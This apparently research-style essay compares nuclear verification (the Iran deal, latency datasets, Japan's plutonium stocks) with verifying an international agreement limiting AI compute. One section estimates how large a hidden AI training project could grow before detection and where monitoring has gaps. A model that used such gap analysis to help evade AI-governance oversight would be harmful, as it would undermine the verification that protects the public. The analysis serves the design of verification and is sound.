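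A programme is more likely to be discovered if it has to hide more links. Suppose each hidden link has a 20 percent chance of discovery in a year. A programme that hides one link and takes the rest from declared stocks has an 80 percent chance of going unnoticed for the year. If it has to hide four, and the risks are independent, its chance falls to 41 percent. The real drop would be somewhat smaller, because a single defector might expose several links at once.

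Inspectors would therefore monitor Iran's uranium supply from the mines onward. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they would also continuously watch the production and storage of centrifuge rotors (the spinning tubes) and bellows (their flexible joints). Iran had to buy nuclear equipment, and ordinary equipment with nuclear uses, through a channel overseen by the deal's parties. If foreign intelligence agencies caught it buying such goods elsewhere, the purchase itself would be evidence of cheating. Iran also agreed to return to Modified Code 3.1, which requires a country to report a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one.

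The Additional Protocol gave inspectors a way to follow up such leads, including at military sites, and the JCPOA put a time limit on disputes over access. If Iran refused a request, it had 14 days to settle the matter with the IAEA. A commission of the deal's parties then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it. If Iran still refused after these 24 days, it would be in breach and sanctions could return.

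Critics had expected inspectors to be able to go anywhere at any time, as Ernest Moniz had suggested in April 2015. The Washington Examiner's *Former Nuclear Inspector* reported the objection that Iran would use the delay before an inspection to clean up its secret sites. Acton answered in Foreign Policy's *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal* (2015) that uranium is very hard to clean up. Inspectors found nuclear material at the Kalaye Electric workshop, which Iran had scrubbed after the revelations of 2002, and at the site of the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, where Syria had tried to remove the traces.

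Acton's answer is persuasive for enrichment plants, but it doesn't cover work that uses no nuclear material, such as making a bomb's electronics or testing its explosives, where 24 days could be long enough to remove the evidence. Sampling also can't find a plant whose location nobody suspects. Eisenstadt noted that centrifuge plants use little electricity for their output and that sensors can detect their emissions only within a few hundred metres to a few kilometres.

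### The argument over which path was likelier

In 2007, US intelligence agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iran would favour secret sites. Several analysts therefore concluded during the talks that the negotiators were focusing on the wrong thing. Acton noted that the IAEA had found six states in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden activities they should have reported, and none had tried to divert declared material while inspectors watched. He would have accepted more centrifuges in exchange for wider access, including the right to take samples in any public place and to interview scientists without minders.

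Jeffrey Lewis, a non-proliferation specialist in Monterey, went further. *A compromise proposal for nuclear talks with Iran* (The Guardian, 2014) quotes his view that limits on centrifuges were "a fool's errand" because a visible stock of highly enriched uranium would only invite an attack. Gary Samore, who had advised President Obama on weapons of mass destruction, also thought sneakout much more likely. But *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (Common Dreams, 2014) reports him saying that breakout time would still be "the test for any deal" because it was the only way to measure one.

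David Albright disagreed, telling the Senate in December 2014 that the 2007 judgement was out of date because Iran had few centrifuges then and was secretly building Fordow. Fordow's exposure had turned Russia against Iran and made sanctions easier to pass. He expected Iran to build up its capacity legally at declared sites and decide later whether to misuse them, build secret ones or do both. Dore Gold, a former Israeli ambassador to the UN, objected in *Inspections* (2014) to proposals that relied on unusually strong inspections instead of deep cuts in Iran's uranium and centrifuges. The Guardian article added that if breakout time were very short, any glitch in monitoring could set off a crisis, and that glitches often have innocent causes.

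Einhorn thought Iran's choice between breakout at declared sites and sneakout at secret ones was "not obvious". A secret network is a violation from the day it exists, and other governments can discover it at any time while it is being built or run. A declared plant is legal until the state starts using it to make a weapon, but other governments will then almost certainly find out, and the state has to finish the weapon before they can stop it.

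Acton's six cases are good evidence of what states do when inspectors watch their declared plants closely, but weaker evidence that limits on those plants are unnecessary, because the risk of quick discovery there is probably part of why states cheated at hidden sites. North Korea also shows that a state can cheat at both hidden and declared sites. After years of concealment, it expelled the inspectors in 2002 and then extracted plutonium from spent fuel they had been monitoring.

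Limits on declared programmes also hamper hidden ones, which need a source of uranium, parts and skilled workers. By July 2015 Acton himself welcomed the longer breakout time, but still thought the inspection measures mattered more. After the attacks of 2025, inspectors were shut out of much of Iran's programme, including an enrichment plant at Isfahan that they had never visited. Salem reports in *Iran's nuclear program will value "stealth, not speed," many facilities left standing* that Lewis still maintained that "stealth, not speed" mattered most.

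### How large a hidden AI project could be

An AI agreement would need a similar pair of checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between accounting for all the work done in known data centres, which auditors could visit, and showing that nobody has a hidden one.

The AI Futures Project gives the most detailed figures for hidden projects in a supplement to *AI 2040*, which also explains its estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. It estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that a well-run Chinese effort that started diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for later detection. The scenario itself assumes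 a hidden project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

The missing 1.5 percent is thus close to the top of the supplement's range. The percentage also depends on whose chips are counted. *Introducing Plan A* applies the 98.5 percent to both China's chips and the world's, but if China held a tenth of the world's chips, 1.4 percent of the world total would be 14 percent of China's.

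A quarter of one percent of the chips would still be 500,000 H100s. At the rate used earlier for a well-run cluster, they would finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 14 hours and reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in under an hour and a half. A hidden project of this size is tolerable under Plan A only because the monitored world would be so far ahead. About half of the 200 million chips would be doing AI research, giving the open effort roughly 200 times the compute of the hidden one. The forecasters calculate that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

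That decade also gives others time to find the project. If the chance of discovery were 10 percent a year, a ten-year project would have about a one-in-three chance of staying hidden throughout. At 20 percent, its chance would be about one in nine. Einhorn's point about secret nuclear networks applies here too, since a slow project risks exposure every year.

Online readers of the scenario criticized the estimate from both directions. One argued that a human brain performs about a petaFLOP (10^15 operations) a second, so 1.5 million H100-equivalents would match well over a million brains. The same reader asked what would stop a secret team from rediscovering the methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. The comparison with brains proves little, because nobody knows how to turn that much computation into that many minds. The question about methods is more serious. The forecasters answer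 that methods leak to hidden projects while chips do not, which is why Plan A lets compute grow but holds back research into better algorithms. A secret team could still discover a method independently, and one large improvement could shorten the decade considerably.

Another reader thought the danger was overstated. He believed that in a world so alarmed that governments had begun dismantling the chip industry, spies would have more than a 70 percent chance of uncovering a covert project. He doubted that the United States or China would even try one. He also believed that most chips fail after about five years, which would cripple a project that couldn't replace them. A third reader replied that no matter how frightened both governments were, each would still gain from having a slightly more powerful AI than the agreement allowed. The forecasters acknowledge that their own team disagreed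 about covert projects and that they remain very uncertain.

Recent smuggling makes the assumed size plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for only about 300,000. The estimate shows how many chips can go missing from sales records, but the smugglers did not have to hide them from the Chinese government or from international inspectors, so it doesn't show how many could run undetected for a decade.

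Baker and colleagues want to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, which is harder because such a project is perhaps a hundred times smaller than the one in *AI 2040*. They give no odds of success. They conclude that states could eventually have several independent ways to check, but that technical checks on the chips could be evaded until engineers make substantial progress. States could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work sooner, with uncertain results.

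### Which nuclear clues have an AI counterpart

| Nuclear evidence | AI counterpart | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium supplies and centrifuge parts | Records of chip production and ownership | Well for new chips, which few factories can make; less well for chips already sold |
| Purchases outside the approved channel | Unlicensed chip sales | Partly, since smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands |
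| Satellite images and power use | The same, plus cooling equipment | Better for large sites, poorly for small ones |
| Defectors, interviews and spying | The same | Well, with the same uncertainty |
| Uranium particles on surfaces | None | Computation leaves no such residue |
| A significant quantity | None agreed | Better methods keep reducing the compute needed |

Large data centres are easier to see than centrifuge plants. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, 500,000 H100s would draw about 700 megawatts, close to the 691 that Epoch AI attributes to Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Newer chips would need less power for the same performance. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's researchers search satellite images and building permits, then count cooling fans to estimate a site's power. In November 2025 their map covered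 about 15 percent of the AI compute that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. They warned that they could miss many sites under 100 megawatts, and that their cooling estimates could be off by a factor of two. A government with spy satellites and the right to inspect would do better, but nobody has tested how much better.

The largest gap is that AI training leaves no residue. A 24-day dispute over access would do little harm at an enrichment plant, because the uranium particles would still be there. In 24 days, 500,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10^26 operations, enough for forty training runs of 10^25 FLOP each, and their operators could copy the finished model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues propose chips that securely record their own activity, which might give inspectors evidence to examine afterwards. But many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet, and a hidden project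 using older chips would have no such records.

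## Measuring latency across countries

Negotiators worked out Iran's breakout time from centrifuges and stockpiles that inspectors had counted. Nobody has figures like that for every country over several decades, so political scientists comparing latent states use cruder measures built from public records. Their totals differ widely, and much of the spread comes from what each researcher chose to count. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, discusses a much-repeated Greenpeace claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months, which Greenpeace attributed to Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 countries that have had latency at some point. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) count 31, and note that the loosest definition in earlier work could include as many as 69.

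### Adding up industries

The oldest way to measure latency is to check whether a country has the industries that a bomb programme would draw on. In his 1984 book *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, Stephen Meyer checked countries against ten indicators, including steel, cement and electricity production, and concluded that 34 had the capacity to build a bomb. Richard Stoll later covered 68 countries between 1946 and 1992. He assumed that any country could obtain uranium after 1970, which raised his count of capable countries to the high 40s.

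Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke then revised Meyer's list for an article on why states seek nuclear weapons, published in 2007. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, explain the coding. The unit of observation is the country-year, meaning one country in one year, and the data cover 192 countries from 1938 to 2002, or 8,278 country-years. A country earns one point for each of the following:

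- known uranium deposits, or past uranium production
- production of crude steel or aluminium
- production of nitric or sulphuric acid
- production of nitrogen fertiliser, as a sign that it could make explosives
- production of motor vehicles and of radios or televisions, as a sign of skill with electronics and explosives
- more than three years' experience of running a nuclear reactor
- at least 200 megawatts of generating capacity, or electricity output equivalent to 50,000 tons of oil

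Each indicator is a yes-or-no entry, and a country's score is the sum, from 0 to 7. Jo and Gartzke chose yes-or-no entries because they saw no clear way to decide how much steel or acid would be enough. They dropped three of Meyer's indicators, including cement, as too easy to meet. They also published two versions of the index, one that assumes a country keeps an ability once it has shown it and one that removes the point when production stops.

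Jo and Gartzke's index correlates at 0.987 with Meyer's, but this is weak evidence that either is accurate, because the two share most of their components. Neither includes enrichment or reprocessing plants. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all had the top score on Jo and Gartzke's index in 2001. All four had research reactors, but none could make fissile material.

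### Listing the plants

Each row of Fuhrmann and Tkach's Nuclear Latency dataset is one enrichment or reprocessing plant, and the data run from 1939 to 2012. They started with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, reasoning that a country without one was very unlikely to build anything more advanced. They required at least two independent sources to list a plant, and five to conclude that a country had never tried to build one. Of the 69 countries, 38 met the second standard. The other 31 had built 241 plants, and ten of those countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons. The public copy in Wolfram Research's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (2016) has 253 plants.

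The dataset records each plant's dates of construction and operation, technology, and size (laboratory, pilot or commercial). It also records whether the plant had a military purpose, whether the state began it in secret, whether foreign governments helped, and whether the IAEA or a regional agency applied safeguards. A plant is included once construction starts, even if it never runs. Two technologies at one site count as two plants. A plant that moves also counts twice, as when Iran shifted its enrichment work from the Kalaye Electric workshop to Natanz.

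In their own analysis, Fuhrmann and Tkach reduced this detail to a yes-or-no measure, counting a state without nuclear weapons as latent in any year when it had at least one plant running. They found tentative evidence that latent states were less often the targets of military disputes.

### Inferring a hidden score

Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, objected to how earlier researchers combined their indicators. Adding up points treats a fertiliser factory and a reactor as equally informative, and it ignores errors in the records. Smith and Spaniel returned to the country-year as the unit of analysis. Their data cover 8,086 country-years from 1938 onward and include sixteen yes-or-no indicators. Seven of these match Jo and Gartzke's. The other nine cover two kinds of reactor, enrichment, reprocessing, submarines, nuclear tests, and whether the state had explored, pursued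 or obtained nuclear weapons.

They then estimated each country's "nuclear proficiency" using item response theory, a method best known for scoring exams. Some exam questions are harder than others, and some are better at separating strong candidates from weak ones. In a standard version of the model, the probability that a country with proficiency θ shows a given indicator is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

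where b is the difficulty of the indicator and a is how sharply it separates countries. Suppose two countries have proficiencies of 0 and 2, and an indicator has a difficulty of 1. If a is 2, the stronger country has an 88 percent chance of showing the indicator and the weaker one has a 12 percent chance, so seeing it is good evidence of proficiency. If a is only 0.5, the chances are 62 and 38 percent, and seeing it is much weaker evidence.

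The researchers estimate a, b and the countries' scores together from the data, and each score has a margin of error. In *Almost Nuclear*, a set of slides on this research, Martinec describes reprocessing, power plants and weapons exploration as relatively noisy indicators. Martinec also notes that the model doesn't explicitly account for change over time, so in effect it treats Brazil in 1989 and Brazil in 1990 as two separate countries.

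### Brazil under each design

By the mid-1970s Brazil had steel mills, car factories, known uranium deposits and a research reactor running since 1957. It should therefore have scored all seven points on Jo and Gartzke's index before its armed forces began their secret nuclear projects. Jo and Gartzke date Brazil's weapons programme from 1978 to 1990, when President Collor ended it and Brazil signed a declaration of common nuclear policy with Argentina. But they code the programme as a separate variable, so its start and end don't affect the index.

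In the Nuclear Latency dataset, Brazil's plants include a laboratory for laser enrichment and a pilot centrifuge plant. Brazil kept enriching uranium after it gave up its weapons projects, and the IAEA's *Annual Report for 2019* (2020) lists five Brazilian enrichment plants under safeguards. The latent score differs from the other measures because it uses weapons activity as evidence of proficiency. If Smith and Spaniel's data use the same dates for Brazil's weapons programme, Brazil's estimated proficiency would drop after 1990, even though its engineers had not lost any knowledge.

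The table applies each set of rules to three changes in Brazil's programme.

| Change in Brazil | Jo and Gartzke's index | Fuhrmann and Tkach's plant list | Smith and Spaniel's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins enriching uranium in secret | No change | Becomes latent | Rises |
| Ends its weapons projects | No change | Stays latent | Falls |
| Adds an industrial plant to its smaller ones | No change | Stays latent, with a new commercial-size entry | No change |

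The plant list is the most useful of these for estimating how soon Brazil could have built a bomb. It at least shows when Brazil gained the means to make fissile material, and it doesn't count a political decision as a loss of skill.

### What the coding hides

Even the plant list can't show breakout time. Iran was enriching uranium before the 2015 deal, during it and after the United States left, so a yes-or-no entry for enrichment would have stayed at "yes" while Iran's breakout time lengthened severalfold and then shrank again. The size categories wouldn't help much either, because a commercial plant can lose thousands of centrifuges without shrinking to laboratory scale. To track these changes, a dataset would need each plant's capacity in separative work units (SWU) and the state's stockpile at each level of enrichment.

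About 40 percent of the plants in the Nuclear Latency dataset are laboratories. Algeria's only plant in the data is a laboratory with shielded cells for handling radioactive material, yet the country counts as latent under the same rule as the Netherlands, which has an industrial plant at Almelo. Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge the problem and suggest that other researchers can leave the laboratories out. That choice greatly affects which countries count. They report that Nelson and Sprecher counted only states with large-scale production plants in a 2010 study, which left Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands.

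Laboratories may also have different political effects from larger plants. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) looked separately at openly operated laboratory-scale plants and found that the United States was more cooperative towards the states that had them. Combining these with secret military plants could hide that pattern.

Some listed plants no longer operate. According to the IAEA, Belgium still had a reprocessing plant under safeguards in 2019, although its plant at Mol had stopped operating in 1974. Fuhrmann and Tkach account for this by recording when plants closed, but a simple count of safeguarded plants would include closed ones.

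Secret plants cause a different kind of error. Of the 31 countries in the dataset, 21 built at least one plant covertly, and a list compiled in any given year leaves out undiscovered plants. Once someone exposes a plant, researchers enter it from the year construction began, so the historical record includes plants that other governments didn't know about at the time. Fuhrmann and Tkach mark which plants began in secret, but they don't record when outsiders found out. Anyone studying how governments react to latency needs that date.

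Jo and Gartzke date most undeclared weapons programmes from the year in which a suspect state's nuclear activity noticeably increased, so civilian activity counts as evidence of intent. They date Iran's programme from 1974, when the Shah's government founded an atomic energy organisation and obtained a ten-year fuel contract with the United States. Researchers also classify the same countries differently. Levite counted the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland among the states that tried for nuclear weapons and gave up, but Jo and Gartzke list no programme for any of them. In 2026, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, described Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as latent states with no intention of building weapons, whereas Narang classes Argentina, Brazil and Japan as hedgers.

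It is safer to code decisions and facilities separately. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, covers only the decisions. He finds that 31 countries at least explored a weapons programme, 16 launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach's total is also 31, but this is a coincidence, because a country can explore a weapons programme without building a plant, and vice versa.

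### What Epoch AI already measures

AI has no equivalent of these datasets yet, though Epoch AI collects much of the raw material. Its data-centre map has one entry per site, like Fuhrmann and Tkach's list. According to 404 Media, entries give the owner, power use and construction cost, along with satellite images of the site's growth. For xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Epoch AI estimates that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips are in operation, based partly on Elon Musk's tweets.

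One advantage of the map over the nuclear list is that Epoch AI can estimate what share it has missed, while Fuhrmann and Tkach can't. Epoch AI compared its sites with the total number of chips that manufacturers have delivered and estimated its coverage at 15 percent. It also keeps a list of chip clusters, which are groups of chips networked to work on the same job. Clusters are a better unit than buildings for judging who could carry out a large training run.

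Epoch AI has also measured the gap between the best American and Chinese models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate of about seven months from Epoch AI researcher Luke Emberson. The estimate comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which uses a form of item response theory to combine results from many benchmarks. The index therefore closely resembles ν-CLEAR, with AI models in place of countries and benchmarks in place of factories and reactors.

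A lag in months is easier to interpret than an abstract score, but it isn't a breakout time. Suppose an agreement forbids a capability that the leading country could reach in one month. A country seven months behind and progressing at the same pace would need eight months, or eight times as long. The same lag matters far less if the leader is two years from the forbidden capability, because the times are then 24 and 31 months.

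The follower's pace could also change, since it might catch up faster by copying the leader's methods or fall behind if it runs short of chips. The estimate also leaves out unreleased models, and a violator's most advanced model would probably be one of them.

### Why country-years fit AI badly

Argentina started building its Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant in 1979 and began operating it in 1987, so a researcher with yearly data could follow its progress. Data centres go up much faster. Finke cites Epoch AI figures in which the quickest frontier data centre took about four months to build, and the shortest planned time for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. A site built in four months could be absent from a yearly dataset one year and complete the next.

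Chips also wear out and become outdated. Jo and Gartzke assume that a country keeps an ability once it has shown it, which is reasonable for steelmaking but would be badly wrong for chips. Suppose chips last five years and a country's stock is evenly spread by age. If the country stops buying, it loses a fifth of the stock in the first year. But if better methods continue to cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, the remaining four-fifths can do 2.4 times as much as the whole stock could the year before. A dataset that recorded only the number of chips would show a decline while the country's capability grew. A single figure combining chips and methods would not show which of them had changed.

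Renting makes it hard to assign compute to a country. Fuhrmann and Tkach could usually attribute a plant to a single state, because only 20 of the 241 plants in their article have owners in more than one country. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, rent compute from companies including Oracle and Amazon. Epoch AI warns, as 404 Media reports, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much they use. The host country can cut the power, the owner can shut out a tenant, and the tenant decides what to train. Under Plan A, China's new data centres would be in Canada, so adding up compute by host country would count China's chips as Canada's.

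### What an AI dataset should contain

A plant-level design could cope with most of these problems if each row described one site in one month.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Capacity | H100-equivalents installed and running, with a range of uncertainty |
| Age | Chip models and delivery dates |
| Networking | How many of the chips can work on a single training run |
| Control | Host country, owner, tenants, and anyone else able to shut the site down |
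| Discovery | When construction began, and when outsiders learned of it |
| Monitoring | Who can inspect the site, and whether they can check what the chips are doing |

Researchers should keep two other kinds of information in separate files. One would track how much computation each capability requires, so that users could update old entries as methods improve. The other would record what governments and companies have said or decided about building forbidden systems, so that intent isn't counted as skill, as it is in ν-CLEAR.

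A latent score could help measure research ability, which a list of sites can't. Researchers could estimate a score for each developer from its benchmark results, past training runs and published methods, then combine the scores of developers that answer to the same government. They would have to replace the benchmarks often, because a test that every model passes no longer distinguishes between them, much as cement production was too common to distinguish between countries. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular tests.

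Turning the score into a breakout time is harder. Smith and Spaniel could compare their scores with a record of which countries had built the bomb. For an AI capability that nobody has reached, researchers would have to guess how far up the scale it lies, and any error in that guess would affect every party's estimated breakout time.

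## Why Japan's capability has been tolerated

Japan is better equipped to make nuclear weapons than any other state without them. It runs an industrial enrichment plant, owns tonnes of separated plutonium and has spent three decades building a large reprocessing plant. No government has bombed these plants or imposed sanctions over them, and the United States has consented in advance to most of what Japan does there. But American officials at first tried to stop Japan from reprocessing, and some of its neighbours still object.

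### What Japan has

At the end of 2025 Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Most of it is still in Britain and France, where companies reprocessed Japanese spent fuel under contract. The right-hand column divides each amount by the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg.

| Where the plutonium is | Kilograms | Significant quantities |
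|---|---|---|
| Japan, reprocessing plants | 3,781 | 470 |
| Japan, fuel fabrication plant | 3,907 | 490 |
| Japan, reactors and research sites | 2,224 | 280 |
| Britain | 21,693 | 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 | 1,600 |
| Total | about 44,400 | 5,550 |

The total overstates what Japan could use at short notice. Britain and France would be very unlikely to ship plutonium to a government that had decided to build bombs, so the relevant stock is the 9.9 tonnes in Japan, or about 1,240 significant quantities. Japanese spent fuel contains another 201 tonnes, but Japan would have to reprocess the fuel to extract it.

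Japan currently has no plant that can reprocess spent fuel on a large scale. Its pilot plant at Tokai has closed, and the much larger one at Rokkasho, in the far north of Japan's main island, is unfinished. Construction at Rokkasho began in 1993, and the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, announced the 27th delay in August 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). The deadline is now the end of March 2027, but Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) quotes the prefecture's governor as saying completion "will definitely be delayed" again. In June the operator finished explaining the plant's design to the regulator, more than half a year late, and expected to need another three or four months to correct its application, according to a Kyodo report in Saitama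 Shimbun, *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026).

Rokkasho's enrichment plant does operate. *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, from the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, lists seven cascades of 150,000 separative work units (SWU) a year each, of which only one was running in early 2026. That cascade has about 30 times the capacity that the 2015 deal allowed Iran. If Japan rearranged the cascade to make weapons-grade uranium, it could in principle produce a significant quantity from natural uranium in about 12 days. The operator wants to reach 450,000 SWU a year by 2029.

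Japan also has skilled nuclear engineers and a space programme. Its Epsilon rocket, which first flew in 2013, burns solid fuel, as most modern long-range missiles do, and its Hayabusa probes have sent capsules back through the atmosphere. To build a missile force, Japan would still need warheads that survive re-entry, guidance to a target on the ground, and protected launchers.

### How close that is to a bomb

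Weapons designers want plutonium that is at least 93 percent plutonium-239. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 together make up only 67 percent of the stock in Japan, according to the Cabinet Office. Most of the rest is plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously. One of these neutrons can start the chain reaction before the explosives have fully compressed the metal, so the bomb blows itself apart early with a reduced yield. Some of the other isotopes heat the metal or make it more dangerous to handle.

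Japanese officials and nuclear companies have often argued that reactor-grade plutonium is impractical for weapons. The US Department of Energy rejected this in a 1997 assessment of plutonium disposal, concluding that a state using a simple, first-generation design could count on a yield of at least one or a few kilotons, and that an advanced nuclear-weapon state could get yields comparable to those from weapons-grade plutonium. The United States had tested a device made with what it called reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, although critics doubt that the material would fit today's definition. The IAEA applies its 8 kg threshold to nearly all plutonium, exempting only material with at least 80 percent plutonium-238.

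The objection therefore applies much more to how reliable and convenient a Japanese weapon would be than to whether Japan could make one. Even a one-kiloton explosion could devastate the centre of a city. But a government that wanted a dependable arsenal without testing might prefer uranium, or run a reactor on short cycles to make better plutonium. Either choice would give inspectors more to notice.

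Commentators often say Japan would need six months to build a nuclear weapon. In 2006 the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported on an internal government study that expected a prototype of a small warhead to take three to five years and cost 200 to 300 billion yen. The timelines differ partly because a crude device and a missile warhead are very different projects, so both could be roughly right.

Neither estimate is a breakout time as negotiators used the term for Iran. If reactor-grade plutonium counts as bomb material, Japan's breakout time is already zero, and the IAEA allows one to three weeks for turning plutonium oxide into metal parts. Nearly all the months or years in these estimates are for later work that breakout time excludes. A one-year minimum like Iran's would be meaningless for Japan unless the country first gave up its domestic plutonium and most of its enrichment capacity.

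### How Washington came to consent

The United States supplied most of Japan's reactor fuel, and a 1968 agreement required Japan to get US consent before reprocessing it. In April 1977 President Carter, alarmed by India's nuclear test three years earlier, indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States and urged other countries to do the same. Japan was about to start up a French-designed reprocessing plant at Tokai that could handle about 200 tonnes of spent fuel a year.

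Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda's government replied that a country with almost no oil or uranium needed plutonium as fuel. It also invoked the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear energy and complained that Western European countries were free to reprocess. After months of talks, the two governments compromised in September 1977. Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel over two years. In return, it postponed a plant for making pure plutonium oxide, agreed to study ways of keeping the plutonium mixed with uranium, and let the IAEA test new safeguards equipment at Tokai.

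Japan later adopted a process that produces a mixed powder of about half plutonium and half uranium. This was a modest obstacle, since anyone who seized the powder would have to separate the plutonium chemically, but the IAEA's timetable allows no more time for mixed oxide than for pure oxide. The 99-tonne limit on fuel was also loose. Rokkasho's planned output is about 8 kg of plutonium per tonne of fuel, and even if the fuel of the 1970s contained less, two years at Tokai could have yielded dozens of significant quantities. Carter obtained closer inspection and a precedent for negotiated limits, and Japan opened its plant.

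For the next decade Japan had to keep asking the United States for permission. A new agreement, in force from July 1988, gave Japan advance consent for 30 years to reprocess American-supplied fuel, use the plutonium at listed facilities, and send spent fuel to Britain and France. Critics in Congress objected that the United States was giving up its best chance to intervene, but the agreement let the United States suspend consent if the risk of proliferation or the threat to its own security rose significantly.

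When the agreement's initial 30-year term ended in July 2018, neither government asked to renegotiate, and the agreement continued automatically. Either side can now end it on six months' notice, so Japan no longer has a guarantee of how long its permission will last. American officials were pressing Japan to reduce its plutonium when the initial term ended.

### What became of the 2018 pledge

Two weeks after the extension, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission promised to reduce the stock and not to let it exceed its existing level. The government would approve only as much reprocessing as reactors needed for fuel. At the end of 2017 the stock was 47.3 tonnes, based on figures in the Japan Times (2019).

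Japan's worldwide plutonium stockpile has since fallen by 2.9 tonnes, or about 6 percent, with more than half of that reduction in 2018. During 2025 Japan neither separated any plutonium nor loaded any into a reactor. It shipped about 1.3 tonnes home from France as finished fuel, which raised the amount in Japan from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes without changing the total. The pledge covers the worldwide total, so Japan can keep it while the stock at home, which matters most for building a bomb quickly, grows. Finished fuel is at least harder to divert than powder, because the assemblies are large, easy to count and bound for particular reactors.

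Official projections show Japan's total plutonium stockpile falling to 43.6 tonnes in fiscal 2027 and rising to 45.0 tonnes in fiscal 2028, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *使用済燃料再処理等実施中期計画の変更について*, a note on the reprocessing plan. The stockpile would still be below the 2018 ceiling, but that one-year increase would reverse more than a third of the reduction since 2017.

The larger test will come if Rokkasho runs as planned. Under the operator's schedule, set out in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant would separate 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year by fiscal 2030. The four reactors now able to burn plutonium fuel would use about 2.1 tonnes a year, so the stock would grow by 1.1 tonnes, or nearly 140 significant quantities, every year. To keep the stock level, the government would have to limit Rokkasho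 to about 260 tonnes of spent fuel a year, a third of the 800 tonnes it was designed to process.

The stock of Japanese plutonium held in Britain is even harder to reduce. In 2011 Britain closed the plant that was supposed to turn it into fuel, and the stock shrank by only 20 kg during 2025.

### What inspectors can vouch for

Japan brought the Additional Protocol into force in 1999. Since 2004 the IAEA has concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material is in peaceful use, and the Cabinet Office reports that it did so again in June 2026. The IAEA checks declared plants and looks for undeclared ones, so its conclusion gives other governments a better basis for trusting Japan than Japan's own assurances.

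Inspectors have difficulty accounting for every kilogram of plutonium in a large reprocessing plant because it passes through tanks and pipes in solution, and some of it sticks to equipment or ends up in waste. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its records for 25 years of reprocessing at Tokai showed 206 kg more plutonium than inspectors could account for, enough for about 26 bombs. Officials later attributed most of the gap to waste and radioactive decay. That left 59 kg unexplained, though nobody has found evidence of diversion.

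At Rokkasho the quantities would be much larger. The IAEA expects measurements at a reprocessing plant to be accurate to about 1 percent. If the plant separates 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error would be 32 kg, or four significant quantities. The agency therefore also relies on cameras, automatic sensors and inspectors who stay at the plant, which could reveal a diversion too small to appear in the accounts.

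Japan publishes more about its plutonium than international guidelines require, but less than it used to. *Reference Material*, which Matsukubo wrote for an anti-nuclear group in Tokyo, points out that since 2022 the government has reported the stocks of two reprocessing operators together, without a breakdown for each stage of the work. IAEA inspectors still see these details, but Japan's neighbours rely more on the public figures, which no longer include them.

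### Why South Korea was refused

Like Japan, South Korea is an American ally with a large nuclear industry, few energy resources of its own and a hostile nuclear-armed neighbour. In the early 1970s President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States warned that the purchase would put the alliance and American help with reactors at risk, and South Korea cancelled it in 1976. The following year the United States agreed to a compromise that let Japan operate its own reprocessing plant at Tokai.

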